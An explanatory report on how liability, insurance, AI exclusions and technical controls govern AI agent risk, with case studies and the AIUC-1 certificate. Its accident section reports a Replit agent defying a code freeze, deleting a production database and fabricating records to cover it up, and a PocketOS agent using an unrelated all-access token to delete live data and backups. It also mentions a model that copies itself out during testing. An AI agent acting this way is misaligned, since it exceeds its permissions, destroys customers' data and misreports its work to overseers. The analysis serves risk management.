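# Insurance, Liability and Industry Coordination as Ways to Govern AI Agent Risk

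## How liability, insurance and technical controls act on AI agent risk

An AI agent is an AI system that receives a goal and takes actions towards it, such as running code or sending payments, with little human oversight. Two companies are usually involved: the developer, which builds the model or the agent, and the deployer, which puts the agent to use. Because an agent acts on live systems itself, its errors can immediately cause financial losses that someone has to bear, whereas a chatbot's wrong answer does damage only if somebody acts on it.

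Insurers distinguish losses by who suffers them. If an agent told to clean up a test database deletes the live one, the deployer has a first-party loss, meaning damage that the insured company suffers itself. An agent that handles payments may send a customer's money to the wrong account, and one looking for a shortcut may break into the servers of a company that has no dealings with the deployer. In both cases the deployer or developer may owe compensation to others, which insurers call third-party liability. A faulty update to a popular model could also make agents fail at thousands of businesses on the same day. This is accumulation risk, where one cause produces claims from many customers at once. *AI Governance through Markets* (Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) lists such shared components among the obstacles to insuring AI.

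Engineers can prevent or limit much of the harm from AI agents with technical controls, which are measures built into a system for that purpose. Examples include permissions that let an agent read a database but not delete from it, isolation from outside networks, monitoring, human approval of each large payment, and backups. Some controls make accidents less likely, while others, such as backups, only reduce the damage. All of them have drawbacks, since approvals take staff time and an agent with fewer permissions does less work. A company therefore has to decide how much control to use, and liability, insurance and regulation all work by changing that decision.

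### Liability and the reason to take care

Liability law makes a company pay for harm it causes to others, even if it was careful (strict liability) or only if it failed to take reasonable care (negligence). Both rules give the company a reason to compare the price of a precaution with the compensation it can expect to avoid paying.

Suppose a company's agents have a 2% chance each year of causing $200 million of harm to outsiders. Isolating the agents properly would cost $1 million a year and cut the chance to 1%. Under strict liability, this would reduce the company's expected bill from $4 million a year (2% of $200 million) to $2 million. Because isolation would save $2 million and cost only $1 million, a solvent, uninsured company would pay for it.

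If the same company had only $50 million in assets, it could not lose more than that, so its expected bill would be $1 million without isolation and $500,000 with it. Isolation would save the company $500,000 but cost $1 million, so the company would go without it. Economists call such a company judgment-proof because it has too few assets to pay for the harm it might cause, which leaves it with too little reason to prevent that harm. The potential harm is still $200 million, of which the victims would recover at most $50 million and absorb the other $150 million.

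The number of AI companies in this position depends on the size of the harm. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) considers a liability of $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers will cover for one company. Based on figures from mid-2025, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could absorb it, but many start-ups plausibly could not. Trout was unsure about OpenAI and Anthropic, which might have been able to raise the money from investors. A much smaller liability would exceed what a small deployer could pay.

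The owners stand to lose more than the $50 million in present assets, because bankruptcy would also take away future profits. In the example, isolation starts to pay once the owners have $100 million at stake, so future profits worth another $50 million would be enough. Trout reports a model by the economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric in which the wish to avoid bankruptcy can lead a company to take more care than is efficient. But in the same model, a company that is more likely to fail from poor profits than from a lawsuit takes even less care than its limited assets alone would predict, because every dollar spent on safety makes failure more likely. Trout suspects that many AI start-ups are in this second situation.

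Under negligence law, the textbook test treats a precaution as reasonable if it costs less than the harm it prevents. Isolation meets that test, so a company that paid for it would owe nothing and save the whole $4 million. In practice, Trout notes, courts mostly compare a company's conduct with its industry's best practice. If isolation is not yet part of that practice, a court may excuse a company that skipped it, in which case the precaution would have saved the company nothing. This is a real weakness for AI agents, which are so new that few practices are settled.

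### What an insurance policy changes

An insurance policy moves some of this cost to an insurer. The company pays a premium for the policy and covers the first part of each loss, called the deductible. The insurer pays the rest up to a limit. Exclusions are kinds of loss that the policy doesn't cover. A well-known problem with insurance is moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else pays for the loss.

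The effect of moral hazard depends heavily on how the insurer sets the premium. Under risk-based pricing, each customer's premium follows that customer's expected losses. If the company insures the full $200 million with no deductible, and we ignore the insurer's costs and profit, it pays $4 million without isolation and $2 million with it. This restores the $2 million saving from isolation, even for the company with $50 million in assets. With a flat premium, the company pays the same with or without isolation, so a solvent company that would have bought the precaution when uninsured drops it.

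| Position of the company | Yearly saving from isolation | Buys it for $1 million? | Yearly chance of harm | Victims receive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solvent, uninsured | $2 million | Yes | 1% | $200 million |
| $50 million in assets, uninsured | $0.5 million | No | 2% | $50 million at most |
| Fully insured, risk-based premium | $2 million | Yes | 1% | $200 million |
| Fully insured, flat premium | Nothing | No | 2% | $200 million |

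But a judgment-proof company will rarely buy insurance voluntarily. The company with $50 million in assets faces an expected cost of $1 million a year if it is uninsured, but would pay at least $3 million for the premium and the precaution together if it were fully insured. Trout draws the standard conclusion that the law has to require insurance, though a large customer could also insist on it by contract. The policy limit need not reach $200 million. With risk-based pricing, a $50 million policy on top of the company's own $50 million puts $100 million at stake, which is just enough for isolation to break even.

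Deductibles do less to prevent rare disasters than one might hope. Under a flat premium, a solvent company would have to bear the first $100 million of the loss before isolation was worth its cost. Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, law professors sceptical of insurers as safety regulators, say that a deductible is the absence of insurance and hardly counts as an insurance tool. Trout replies that even a small deductible can change behaviour more than its size suggests.

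Flat premiums also cause adverse selection. An insurer that cannot tell careful companies from careless ones charges both the average price. Careful companies find this too expensive and leave, so the riskiest customers end up buying the most insurance. Studies of individuals also find the reverse, with overconfident people skipping insurance and anxious people buying it. Trout says it is unclear whether companies behave this way.

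### The insurer's other tools

Pricing is one of several ways an insurer can change what its customers do. *Outsourcing Regulation* (Ben-Shahar and Logue, 2012) catalogues them across other industries.

Insurers can make cover conditional on safeguards. Some cyber insurers require multi-factor authentication before they will write a policy, and Trout imagines insurers requiring defences against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that an agent reads. Insurers can also inspect what they cover. Ben-Shahar and Logue report that pollution insurers send engineers to landfills to examine how the operator built the site and disposes of waste, and to give instruction where needed. For an agent, the equivalent would be to have someone with the relevant expertise examine its permissions, logs and backups.

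Insurers can also encourage honest applications by refusing to pay claims. Checking every statement on every application would cost too much, so an insurer may accept most answers as true and closely examine only the applications of customers who later make a claim. If a customer misrepresented something material, the insurer cancels the policy and denies the claim. This approach costs little, but a victim who was counting on that policy for compensation gets nothing from it.

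Insurers also pay for safety research and lobby for rules. American car insurers fund an institute that crash-tests new models, and they campaigned for compulsory airbags. They are well placed for such work because they gain from benefits spread across many customers, which no single customer can capture. For example, a car owner who fits LoJack, a transmitter that helps recover stolen cars, also deters thieves from stealing other people's cars, without being paid for it. An insurer that covers many of those other cars gains from the deterrence, and insurers have often given discounts of 20% for the device.

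Insurers have a commercial motive to prevent losses. Once an insurer has sold a policy, it keeps the money it would have paid out on any loss it prevents. If it knows of a cheap precaution, it can also require policyholders to take it and use part of the saving to offer lower premiums than its rivals.

### Can insurers do a regulator's job?

Ben-Shahar and Logue go further and argue that private insurers sometimes regulate safety better than the state does. An insurer loses money when it misprices a risk, while an agency that misjudges one does not. Agencies also tend to require a safety measure of everyone or no one, whereas an insurer can charge more to customers who don't adopt it and let them choose. A company that could isolate its agents for $1 million would do so, and one that would have to spend $5 million would pay the higher premium instead. Insurers also turn vague legal duties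 such as "reasonable care" into instructions an engineer can follow, such as a list of required permissions. In their original article, Ben-Shahar and Logue concede that insurers are not always the better regulators and that their incentives can differ from society's.

Risk-based premiums are hard to apply to AI because the risk is hard to measure. Ben-Shahar and Logue liken such a premium to a Pigouvian tax, which equals the harm an activity does to others. Weil and Arnold (2025), in comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, think a tax on AI risk is impractical because nobody can measure the risk in advance. An insurer needs much the same measurement to set a risk-based premium. Trout answers that insurers can use crude proxies, such as the size of a business and its sector. These may well keep the insurer solvent. The resulting premium rises with the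 scale on which a company runs agents, so it discourages running too many, but a company that isolates its agents pays no less.

Abraham and Schwarcz (2022) dispute the general claim. They accept that insurers fight moral hazard, but argue that this mostly offsets risk that insurance itself created, and seldom brings risk below what it would have been without insurance. The example supports them in the case of the solvent company, which isolated its agents when uninsured, stopped under a flat premium, and resumed under risk-based pricing, which took the insurer some effort. They also doubt that competing insurers will spend much on prevention, since a rival with no such expense to recover can win over the newly safe customer with a lower premium. Trout adds, from the wider sceptical literature, that some insurers underprice risk to win market share, and that some steer customers into box-ticking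 or help them hide information.

The company with $50 million in assets, however, already took too little care before it was insured. The sceptics' baseline is therefore poor in its case, and insurance had room to improve on it.

### Trout's model: distortions, then moral hazard

Trout's general model builds on that contrast. (Trout works at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells insurance for AI agents, although the company did not fund the research.) The model starts from an imaginary world where liability works perfectly and every company takes exactly the care it should. In that world, insurance cannot reduce harm efficiently and can only add moral hazard. Real companies face distortions that lead them to take the wrong amount of care, usually too little, and insurers can efficiently reduce the harm from some of these distortions. Insurance has what Trout calls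 a net regulatory effect when the insurer's efforts to prevent losses outweigh the moral hazard that its cover creates. Whether this happens depends on how bad the distortions were before anybody bought insurance and how hard insurers work to prevent losses.

Limited assets are the standard example of what distorts companies' incentives, but Trout lists many more. Safety research costs a lot up front and rivals can copy the results, so competing companies do too little of it. One company's disaster damages the reputation of its whole industry, and the careless company bears only part of that damage. Managers who hold a post for a few years have little reason to spend money preventing an accident that may be twenty years away. People tend to round very small probabilities down to zero, and founders of start-ups are more optimistic than most. If a government looks likely to step in after a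 catastrophe, a company can leave taxpayers to cover some of the losses, which economists call charity hazard. Insurance premiums help with several of these problems because they make companies pay now for the risk of a remote disaster.

According to Trout, the distortions are worst when the harm is rare, very large and falls on third parties. Customers complain or leave when an agent is unreliable, which gives the developer a reason to fix it even without a lawsuit, and people soon learn from frequent accidents how large the losses are. Insurers can still help in these cases by vouching for products that buyers cannot judge for themselves. But Trout sees far more room for improvement in cases such as a model that copies itself to outside servers during testing and then commits major cybercrimes. Commercial insurers are least willing to cover this kind of event, so Trout proposes making insurance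 for it compulsory.

Whether insurers then work to prevent losses depends partly on the type of insurer. Specialists know their customers' business better than general insurers do. A mutual is owned by the companies it insures, so it has a clear interest in cost-effective prevention. Policy size also matters, as industry insiders told Trout that insurers give disproportionate attention to policies with limits above about $100 million. An insurer with most of the market keeps the benefit of its own safety research, which partly addresses the concern that rivals will benefit from it. Under negligence law, though, such an insurer may prefer to keep industry standards unchanged, since a higher standard would expose more of its customers to lawsuits.

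Insurers usually handle new risks by selling small policies and waiting for claims data. This is tolerable when accidents are frequent and minor, but useless for catastrophes. Trout argues from past catastrophes that insurers do fairly well with dangers they have recognised, even very uncertain ones, and badly with dangers they have not thought of. Life insurers, which model pandemics explicitly, came through COVID-19 fairly well, while property insurers, which had failed to recognise their exposure, took substantial losses.

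Trout considers the most severe failure to be that a liability insurer can reduce liability without reducing harm. The insurer saves as much when a lawsuit fails as when an accident is prevented, so it may pay for lawyers rather than engineers where lawyers are cheaper. Researchers have found this in cyber insurance and in insurance against claims by employees. Strict liability ties liability more closely to harm by leaving less to argue about in court.

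The model is mostly theoretical. Trout does not estimate how much insurers correct any of these distortions, and calls for more empirical testing. The model is therefore more useful for identifying where insurance might help than for showing that it does.

### Paying for harm and preventing it

Nearly everything described so far depends on liability. Weil and Arnold make this point in criticizing a draft policy report for California, which suggested that encouraging insurance might by itself lead AI companies to account for the costs they impose on others. A company that does not expect to pay for harm to outsiders has no reason to insure against it. Requiring insurance would not solve the problem, because insurers base liability premiums on what they expect to pay out. If courts never order compensation, the expected payout is zero whether or not the company takes the precaution, so the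 $2 million saving in the example disappears.

First-party insurance, which covers the policyholder's own losses, can exist without liability, but it rewards care that reduces those losses. Ben-Shahar and Logue give the example of American states where people injured in car crashes mostly claim on their own insurer instead of suing the other driver. That insurer has some interest in careful driving, because a crash that hurts others often hurts its own customer too. It has just as much interest in the customer driving a large, heavy vehicle, which protects the people inside but does more damage to everyone else. Similarly, if an AI agent's deployer is insured only for its own losses, its insurer has good reason to ask for database backups but much less reason to ask whether the agent might attack somebody else's database.

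Liability can compensate victims without preventing accidents. Abraham's *Liability Insurance and Accident Prevention* describes tort law's treatment of liability insurance as ambivalent (tort law is the law of compensation for wrongs). The argument for insurance is that an insured defendant is more likely to be able to pay a judgment in full. Under the flat premium in the example, victims receive all $200 million, but the accident is twice as likely as it need be. The American Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund comes close to this in practice. Its main income is a fixed tax per barrel, so careful and careless oil companies pay at the same rate. Trout considers such funds reasonable only alongside stringent regulation.

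Technical controls, by contrast, prevent harm but compensate nobody. A safety rule can require the company with $50 million in assets to adopt a control regardless of how much the company would save by doing so, provided that regulators know which control to require and check that it is in place. Weil and Arnold doubt that policymakers can yet identify the right precautions for AI, where best practices are still developing, and they favour liability partly because it leaves that choice to companies.

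Four questions help to keep these effects apart in any actual case:

1. Who pays? It may be the developer, the deployer, an insurer, the taxpayer or the victim, and the answer often changes once a loss passes a policy's limit or falls under an exclusion.
2. What conduct does the arrangement reward? A discount for isolating agents and a discount for filling in a questionnaire look alike on an invoice.
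3. What would a technical control have done? A backup or a narrower permission might have stopped the loss cheaply, whatever the insurance position.
4. What would a rule have added? It adds most where the company had no financial reason to act, and very little where the company would have bought the control anyway.

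## Everyday agent accidents and the policies that may not cover them

Many accidents with AI systems involve no attacker and no catastrophe. A system does something nobody asked for, and the company using it or that company's customers bear the loss. This happened at Air Canada, Replit and PocketOS between 2022 and 2026.

### Three accidents

In 2022, Air Canada's chatbot told a passenger about a refund policy that did not exist. Rosanes reports in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* that a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for information on its own website and ordered it to compensate the passenger. The airline had to pay 812 Canadian dollars, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a September 2026 paper by Gregory Allen for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think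 tank.

The chatbot was not an agent, but the ruling matters for agents because it made the deployer pay for its system's mistake. Insurance would have been little help because 812 dollars is less than the deductible on most business policies.

Replit sells a service in which an agent writes and runs software for customers. In 2025 a customer, the investor Jason Lemkin, told the agent to freeze all changes, but the instruction was only text and nothing in the system enforced it. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, report that the agent deleted a live production database anyway and made up about 4,000 records, which they describe as a cover-up. Lemkin later said that rolling the database back to an earlier state had restored the data. The loss was therefore mostly time, and the customer bore it first.

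The PocketOS accident is much better documented, because both the founder and the company that hosted the data published accounts. PocketOS makes software that car rental businesses use for bookings, payments and vehicle tracking. On Friday, 24 April 2026, it was using Cursor, a coding tool whose agent was running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The founder, Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, gives this sequence:

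1. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it ran into a credential that did not match.
2. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the hosting company.
3. To do so it needed an API token, which works like a password for programs. It found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains, but the token gave access to everything in the account.
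4. The agent sent a single deletion command, and Railway's system carried it out without asking for confirmation.
5. The volume turned out to hold the live data. The backups stored with it disappeared too. The deletion took nine seconds.

When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. A model's later explanation is weak evidence of why it acted, but the account of what happened doesn't rely on that explanation.

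On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect rental cars and the rental businesses had no record of who they were. The latest backup Crane could find was three months old. Crane spent the day helping the businesses rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails, and contacted lawyers.

Crane wrote this account about 30 hours after the deletion, and the outcome later improved. Writing for Railway, Abdelwahab says in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the company recovered all the data. Railway keeps off-site disaster copies even for customers who have not set up backups. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* also describes the recovery as apparently complete. The lasting loss was therefore the interruption and the manual work, rather than three months of bookings. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS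 Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) puts the outage at 30 hours. Crane did not estimate the loss in money. PocketOS bore part of it, and the rest fell on small rental businesses that had no say in how PocketOS used its agent.

Other companies cannot count on recovering their data the same way. In a later thread on Railway's support forum, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer had wiped a live database by running a command inside it. The customer asked Railway to check for a similar disaster copy, but was told that the two cases were very different, because the PocketOS agent had deleted a whole volume and Railway keeps a snapshot for that kind of event.

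### What the suppliers' contracts leave with the customer

Crane blamed Cursor and Railway, but their contracts would make it hard to recover much from either. *Cursor details AI limitations and forbids some prompts* (Schneider, 2025) describes an update to Cursor's terms under which users bear all the risks of using the AI's suggestions. According to ConductAtlas, which summarises online contracts, the January 2026 terms make users alone responsible for evaluating suggested code and acting on it. Cursor's *Master Services Agreement* rules out any liability for beta features. Railway's terms limit its warranties and cap damages.

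Cursor's wording suits a programmer who reads a suggestion and decides whether to use it. It suits an agent much less well, because the agent at PocketOS sent the command without first giving anyone a suggestion to evaluate. A court might give weight to that difference, but a small company would have to pay for a lawsuit to find out.

Model developers also limit their liability to customers. CSIS quotes OpenAI's standard business terms, which cap its total liability at the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months. That would be $2,400 for a customer paying $200 a month. CSIS says that Anthropic and other developers offer comparable terms. The main exception is intellectual property, where several developers promise to cover claims against their customers. Even large companies often accept these caps because few developers sell the most capable models.

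Such caps weaken suppliers' incentive to prevent accidents, even though suppliers can sometimes do so more cheaply than anyone else. Another Railway customer had lost a volume on 13 April, eleven days before PocketOS did. In the support thread *Postgress volume lost*, a Railway employee replied that deletions through the API were immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour recovery period applied only to deletions through the website's dashboard. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026), dated 1 May, announced the same 48-hour period for the API and gave the deletion by an AI agent as the reason. Bad publicity seems to have prompted the change within a week, after an ordinary support request had failed to do so.

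### The PocketOS loss under three kinds of policy

Crane does not mention insurance, so PocketOS may have had none. Three common kinds of business policy might have applied to the accident.

Cyber insurance can cover a company's own losses as well as claims by others. But Salangsang (2026), in *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?*, points out that cyber policies are usually written with an unauthorised intruder in mind. The PocketOS agent was the company's own and used a valid token, so there may have been no security failure to trigger the policy. PocketOS would have had a better case under one of the cyber policies that also cover accidental system failures. CSIS warns that a policy may not cover what an agent does if it defines "user" as an employee or contractor.

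Professional liability insurance, also called errors and omissions (E&O) insurance, pays when a client claims that the policyholder's service was faulty. A rental business that lost a Saturday's trade could make such a claim against PocketOS, but the policy would not pay for PocketOS's own lost time. Air Canada's mistake also fits this kind of cover. *How AI liability risks are challenging the insurance landscape* cites Daniel Woods, a researcher at the insurer Coalition, as saying that E&O policies may cover some incorrect chatbot answers.

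General liability insurance covers bodily injury, damage to physical property and certain claims arising from advertising, and lost bookings don't fall into any of these categories. Insurers also removed coverage for electronic data from these policies during the 2000s and 2010s, so such a policy would probably have paid PocketOS nothing even before insurers began to exclude AI.

| Policy | Usual trigger | PocketOS's own losses | Claims by rental businesses |
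|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | Security failure, usually by an intruder | Doubtful, unless it covers accidental system failure | Doubtful, as no intruder was involved |
| Professional liability | Client's claim of faulty service | No | Probably, unless an AI exclusion applies |
| General liability | Bodily injury, physical damage or advertising injury | No | Probably not |

Even a policy that mentions AI may pay little. Many cyber insurers now add wording to confirm that a security failure caused by AI still counts as a security failure. That helps a company whose AI lets an intruder in, but it doesn't help in the PocketOS case, which involved no intruder. Salangsang adds that insurers often set a much lower limit for AI claims, so a company with $5 million of cyber cover might have only $500,000 for a loss involving AI.

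### Silent cover and the move to exclusions

Most business insurance policies were written without AI agents in mind. If a policy neither names nor excludes AI losses, the insurer may have to pay for them, which insurers call silent cover. Trout and colleagues estimate that, as of March 2026, more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was in silent cover. This estimate is about exposure, so it does not mean that insurers would pay 90% of the claims. The report comes from Trout's employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which ties its policies to a safety certificate. Rosanes notes that critics see a commercial interest in such warnings.

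Silent cover is bad for both sides. The insurer has charged nothing for the risk and cannot tell how many customers depend on the same model. The customer finds out whether it is covered only after a loss, and perhaps only after a lawsuit. Because the insurer asks no questions about agents, it has no chance to warn the customer about a dangerous access token or a missing backup.

Insurers are now adding AI exclusions to policies that previously did not mention AI. The Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for general liability policies from January 2026. The main form, CG 40 47, removes cover for bodily injury, property damage and advertising claims arising from generative AI. ISO defines generative AI as a machine learning system that can create content or responses, including code. Trout and colleagues call the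 definition workable but object that it treats a program that only returns text the same as an agent that takes actions. In July 2026, ISO's parent company Verisk confirmed that ISO was drafting separate exclusions for agents.

Some insurers have gone much further than the ISO forms. W. R. Berkley filed wording that excludes any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. A customer could lose cover because a plaintiff mentioned AI in a complaint, even if AI had nothing to do with the harm. Several insurers have filed exclusions that also apply to professional liability policies and to policies that protect directors and officers. These exclusions would matter more to a company like PocketOS than the general liability forms, because professional liability was its best chance of cover for its customers' claims.

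By September 2026, more than 60 insurance groups, including Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb, Travelers and AIG, had filed to adopt AI exclusions, according to CSIS. The Information reported in April that state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests. In November, *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) described exclusions as spreading through general liability and E&O policies. But an insurer with an approved exclusion does not have to use it. AIG, for example, said it had no current plans to do so. CSIS notes that nobody has combined the state filings into a national map of what businesses can insure, so the share of companies that have lost cover is unknown.

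Whether insurers are adding or removing AI cover also depends on the type of policy. Rosanes cites research by the broker Willis, which found that professional liability policies went during 2025 from not mentioning AI to either covering it explicitly or carrying absolute exclusions. In June 2026 the insurer CFC added explicit AI cover to seven of its product lines. One company may therefore have clear cover while another with similar agents has none.

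### What underwriters and businesses believe

Insurers know little about how their customers use AI. The Lloyd's Market Association, which represents insurers in the Lloyd's of London market, surveyed 144 market participants in mid-2025, 94% of them underwriters. Nearly half believed their policyholders managed AI risk adequately. In a separate survey of businesses by the consulting firm Deloitte, only one in five reported having a mature system for governing autonomous agents.

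Trout and colleagues take the gap as a sign that underwriters are too optimistic. The comparison is weak evidence for this, because "adequate" is a lower standard than "mature", and the Lloyd's question was about AI in general while Deloitte's was about agents. Underwriters may also have picked better-run customers, although Trout and colleagues doubt this explains the whole gap. Stronger evidence comes from the association's comment, quoted by CSIS, that most answers rested on "views and opinions rather than data" because insurers collect little information about customers' use of AI.

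In a 2026 survey by the broker Gallagher, one in five insurance professionals said their policyholders had already suffered losses linked to AI. This figure does not show what share of policyholders were affected, because it includes professionals who knew of only one loss.

### What an exclusion does to incentives

An AI exclusion can make a company more careful because the company then bears the loss itself. Silent cover has the same effect as the flat premium in the earlier example, where even a solvent company did not pay to isolate its agents. Once the insurer excludes AI, that company faces the whole $200 million loss, so it pays for isolation and the yearly chance of harm falls from 2% to 1%.

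The judgment-proof company with $50 million in assets skips isolation with or without silent cover, so the exclusion leaves the chance of harm at 2%. But victims who would have received $200 million from the insurer now receive at most $50 million, leaving at least $150 million unpaid.

Trout and colleagues accept that exclusions can reduce moral hazard and call them a healthy correction, but warn that they leave a gap in cover. Exclusions can make companies more careful only if companies notice them. Lucas writes that most brokers' clients have not checked whether they are covered, and a company that still believes it is insured has no new reason to be careful. Broad exclusions such as W. R. Berkley's also mainly encourage companies to use less AI, rather than to use it more carefully, because a company that isolates its agents loses its cover for AI claims just as one that gives them every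 password does.

The PocketOS case suggests a further limit. The company stood to lose a lot from a deletion, yet it left a powerful token where its agent could find it. Crane writes that PocketOS would never have stored the token if it had known what the token could do. Bearing a larger share of the loss would not have given the company that knowledge, but an insurer that asked about credentials before selling a policy might have.

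### Does insurers' retreat slow adoption?

CSIS worries more that companies will not use AI at all than that they will use it carelessly. It argues that, for many businesses, an activity they cannot insure is effectively prohibited. Allen's main comparison is with Iranian oil tankers, which the United States and its allies cut off from insurance in 2012. Because nearly all major oil ports require insurance, the ships could not unload. Allen thinks exclusions could have a similar effect on AI, though no government has chosen this result. Insurers have usually offered cover in return for meeting safety conditions, but most are withdrawing it for AI without giving companies a way to regain it.

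The paper makes four proposals:

- The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, would run a database of AI incidents. Companies could report ordinary incidents anonymously, and a new law would require reports of severe ones in healthcare and critical infrastructure.
- State insurance regulators would work with federal agencies to recommend how broad exclusions should be and to map the gaps in cover. They would also set a deadline for insurers to declare whether each type of policy covers AI. Lloyd's imposed a similar requirement for cyber risks from 2019.
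- Congress would prepare a government backstop for catastrophic losses that hit many companies at once, to sit above money from insurers and the AI industry.
- Governments would license independent organisations to check AI systems against measurable standards, so that insurers could tell careful customers from careless ones.

The second proposal would help a company like PocketOS most, because it could learn before an accident whether its policies covered agents. Companies might learn about common failures from the database, but the backstop is irrelevant to accidents of this size. The fourth proposal has a conflict of interest, since the nonprofit Fathom developed the idea of such organisations and funded the paper. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, objects that developers would choose and pay their own checkers, much as banks shopped for favourable credit ratings before the 2008 financial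 crisis. CSIS answers that the checkers would need a public licence and that state bills bar their staff from owning shares in the companies they check. Those rules deal with some conflicts, but a checker could still lose business by being strict.

The evidence that insurance exclusions are slowing AI adoption is weak. In a Geneva Association survey of 600 corporate insurance decision-makers in six countries, more than 90% said they needed cover designed for generative AI, but companies that want cover may still use AI without it. Trout and colleagues cite another survey in which about 60% of business leaders said they had deliberately slowed their use of AI, but the reason they gave was fear of errors and malfunctions. Business spending on advanced AI grew by more than 300% in 2025, but that was before the ISO exclusions took effect, so the growth doesn't show whether they are slowing adoption.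 The tanker comparison is most convincing where companies have to prove they are insured, as many large companies require of their suppliers.

In May 2026, before the CSIS paper appeared, the law professors Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argued that such fears about insuring AI would prove "either exaggerated or unwarranted", because existing policies already pay some AI claims and a specialist market will grow as it did for cyber risks. CSIS responds that cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature and that its own proposals would help AI insurance mature faster. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* is more hopeful about insurers' retreat. It credits nervous cyber insurers in the 2010s with helping to make multi-factor authentication standard. That example supports setting conditions rather than exclusions, since a customer can meet a condition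 and get cover. OECD's *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management* recommends the same approach for AI.

Slower adoption is not always a loss. If a company gives up an agent because it would have to pay for the agent's accidents, the agent may not have been worth its full cost. The stronger objection to blanket exclusions is that they also discourage companies whose agents are well controlled.

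### The price of cover and the price of a control

Specialist insurers now offer AI policies with limits of up to $25 million or $50 million. Their prices are mostly private, but the Geneva Association survey gives a rough idea of what buyers would accept. More than two-thirds of respondents said they would pay at least 10% more in premiums to add generative AI to their cover. For a company that spends $20,000 a year on insurance, that means an extra $2,000 or more a year.

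Several controls that would have prevented or greatly reduced the PocketOS loss cost very little by comparison. The company already kept its test and live systems apart, but one token gave access to both. Crane says Railway offered no way to limit what a token could do. Abdelwahab says narrower tokens existed, including ones restricted to a single project and environment, but concedes that the design steered users towards broader access. Either way, an engineer could have kept the powerful token off the machine the agent was using at almost no cost.

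A business rarely needs to delete a live database, so requiring human approval only for deletions would take very little staff time. Crane wants a confirmation that an agent cannot complete alone, such as a text message to a person. The 48-hour undo that Railway added burdens customers even less, because it delays nobody's work. But it does not cover every kind of deletion, and it did not cover the case of a customer who wiped a database from the inside.

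Backups do cover that case if they are recent and the agent cannot reach them. According to Railway's *Backups*, customers can schedule daily, weekly and monthly copies, which the company keeps for six, 27 and 89 days respectively. But Crane found that deleting a volume also deleted the backups stored with it. A daily copy held with a different company would have limited the loss to a day's bookings, even if Railway had recovered nothing.

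The "rule of two," a recommended safeguard that Trout and colleagues mention, would not have helped PocketOS. It is meant to stop attackers from hijacking an agent, and it allows the agent at most two of three powers: reading untrusted material, seeing private data, and either communicating with outsiders or making important changes. By Crane's account, the PocketOS agent was doing a routine internal task and reading nothing from outsiders, so it could have obeyed the rule and still deleted the database.

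These controls would not have compensated the rental businesses for a lost Saturday, so insurance still has a use. An insurer could also make separate credentials and off-site backups a condition of the policy. Trout and colleagues want underwriters to ask what an agent can access and to request evidence that the company can undo changes, both of which are directly relevant to this accident. But an insurer can set conditions only for the companies that buy its policies. A rule requiring hosting companies to make deletions reversible would have protected all of Railway's customers, including those with no insurance, and Railway made that change within a week of the accident.

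## AIUC-1: a safety certificate tied to an insurance policy

Some insurers do set conditions for AI agents. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), the American start-up where Trout works, arranges cover for companies whose agents pass an audit and tests under its own standard, AIUC-1. The company launched in July 2025 with $15 million from investors including Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic. Insurance Journal (2025) reported at the time that audit results would determine the price and availability of cover, with better terms for safer systems. Rune Kvist, AIUC's chief executive, told Fortune (2025) that this financial incentive was the point. If AIUC keeps to the plan, its pricing will be risk-based.

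### From standard to certificate

Schellman's *What is AIUC-1?* (2026) describes most of the process from the viewpoint of an audit firm, the first that AIUC authorised to assess agents. It usually takes four to eight weeks:

1. The applicant chooses which agent to certify, typically starting with the one that has the most autonomy or the most sensitive data.
2. AIUC compares the applicant's policies, documents and safeguards with the standard and identifies the gaps.
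3. AIUC helps the applicant to close them.
4. AIUC runs simulated attacks and other tests on the agent. They cover hallucinations (false statements that a model makes up), prompt injection, data leaks and unsafe use of tools.
5. An outside auditor such as Schellman examines the evidence and decides whether the agent meets the standard.
6. AIUC reviews the auditor's material and issues the certificate, and the company can then get insurance.

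*Response to Consultation*, AIUC's filing with the Financial Stability Board (an international body that monitors the financial system), comes with the full 15 July 2026 version of the standard. The standard has 51 requirements in six groups.

| Group | Requirements | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A. Data and privacy | 8 | Limit an agent's access to data according to its task and role |
| B. Security | 10 | Test the agent against prompt injection and other attacks |
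| C. Safety | 12 | Block answers on subjects outside the agent's job |
| D. Reliability | 4 | Restrict unsafe use of tools |
| E. Accountability | 15 | Write a plan for hallucinations that cost customers money |
| F. Society | 2 | Have guardrails against help with weapons of mass destruction |

AIUC-1 calls for quarterly testing by outsiders for only six of its 51 requirements, although Stan (2026) writes in *Lovable gets AI agent certification backed by Lloyd's insurance* that every requirement needs it. The six cover adversarial attacks, harmful answers, answers outside the agent's scope, risks that the customer defines, hallucinations and tool use. For the others, the evidence is mostly policies, system settings, logs and the company's own tests. Some requirements are optional, including alerts that send high-risk outputs to a person for review.

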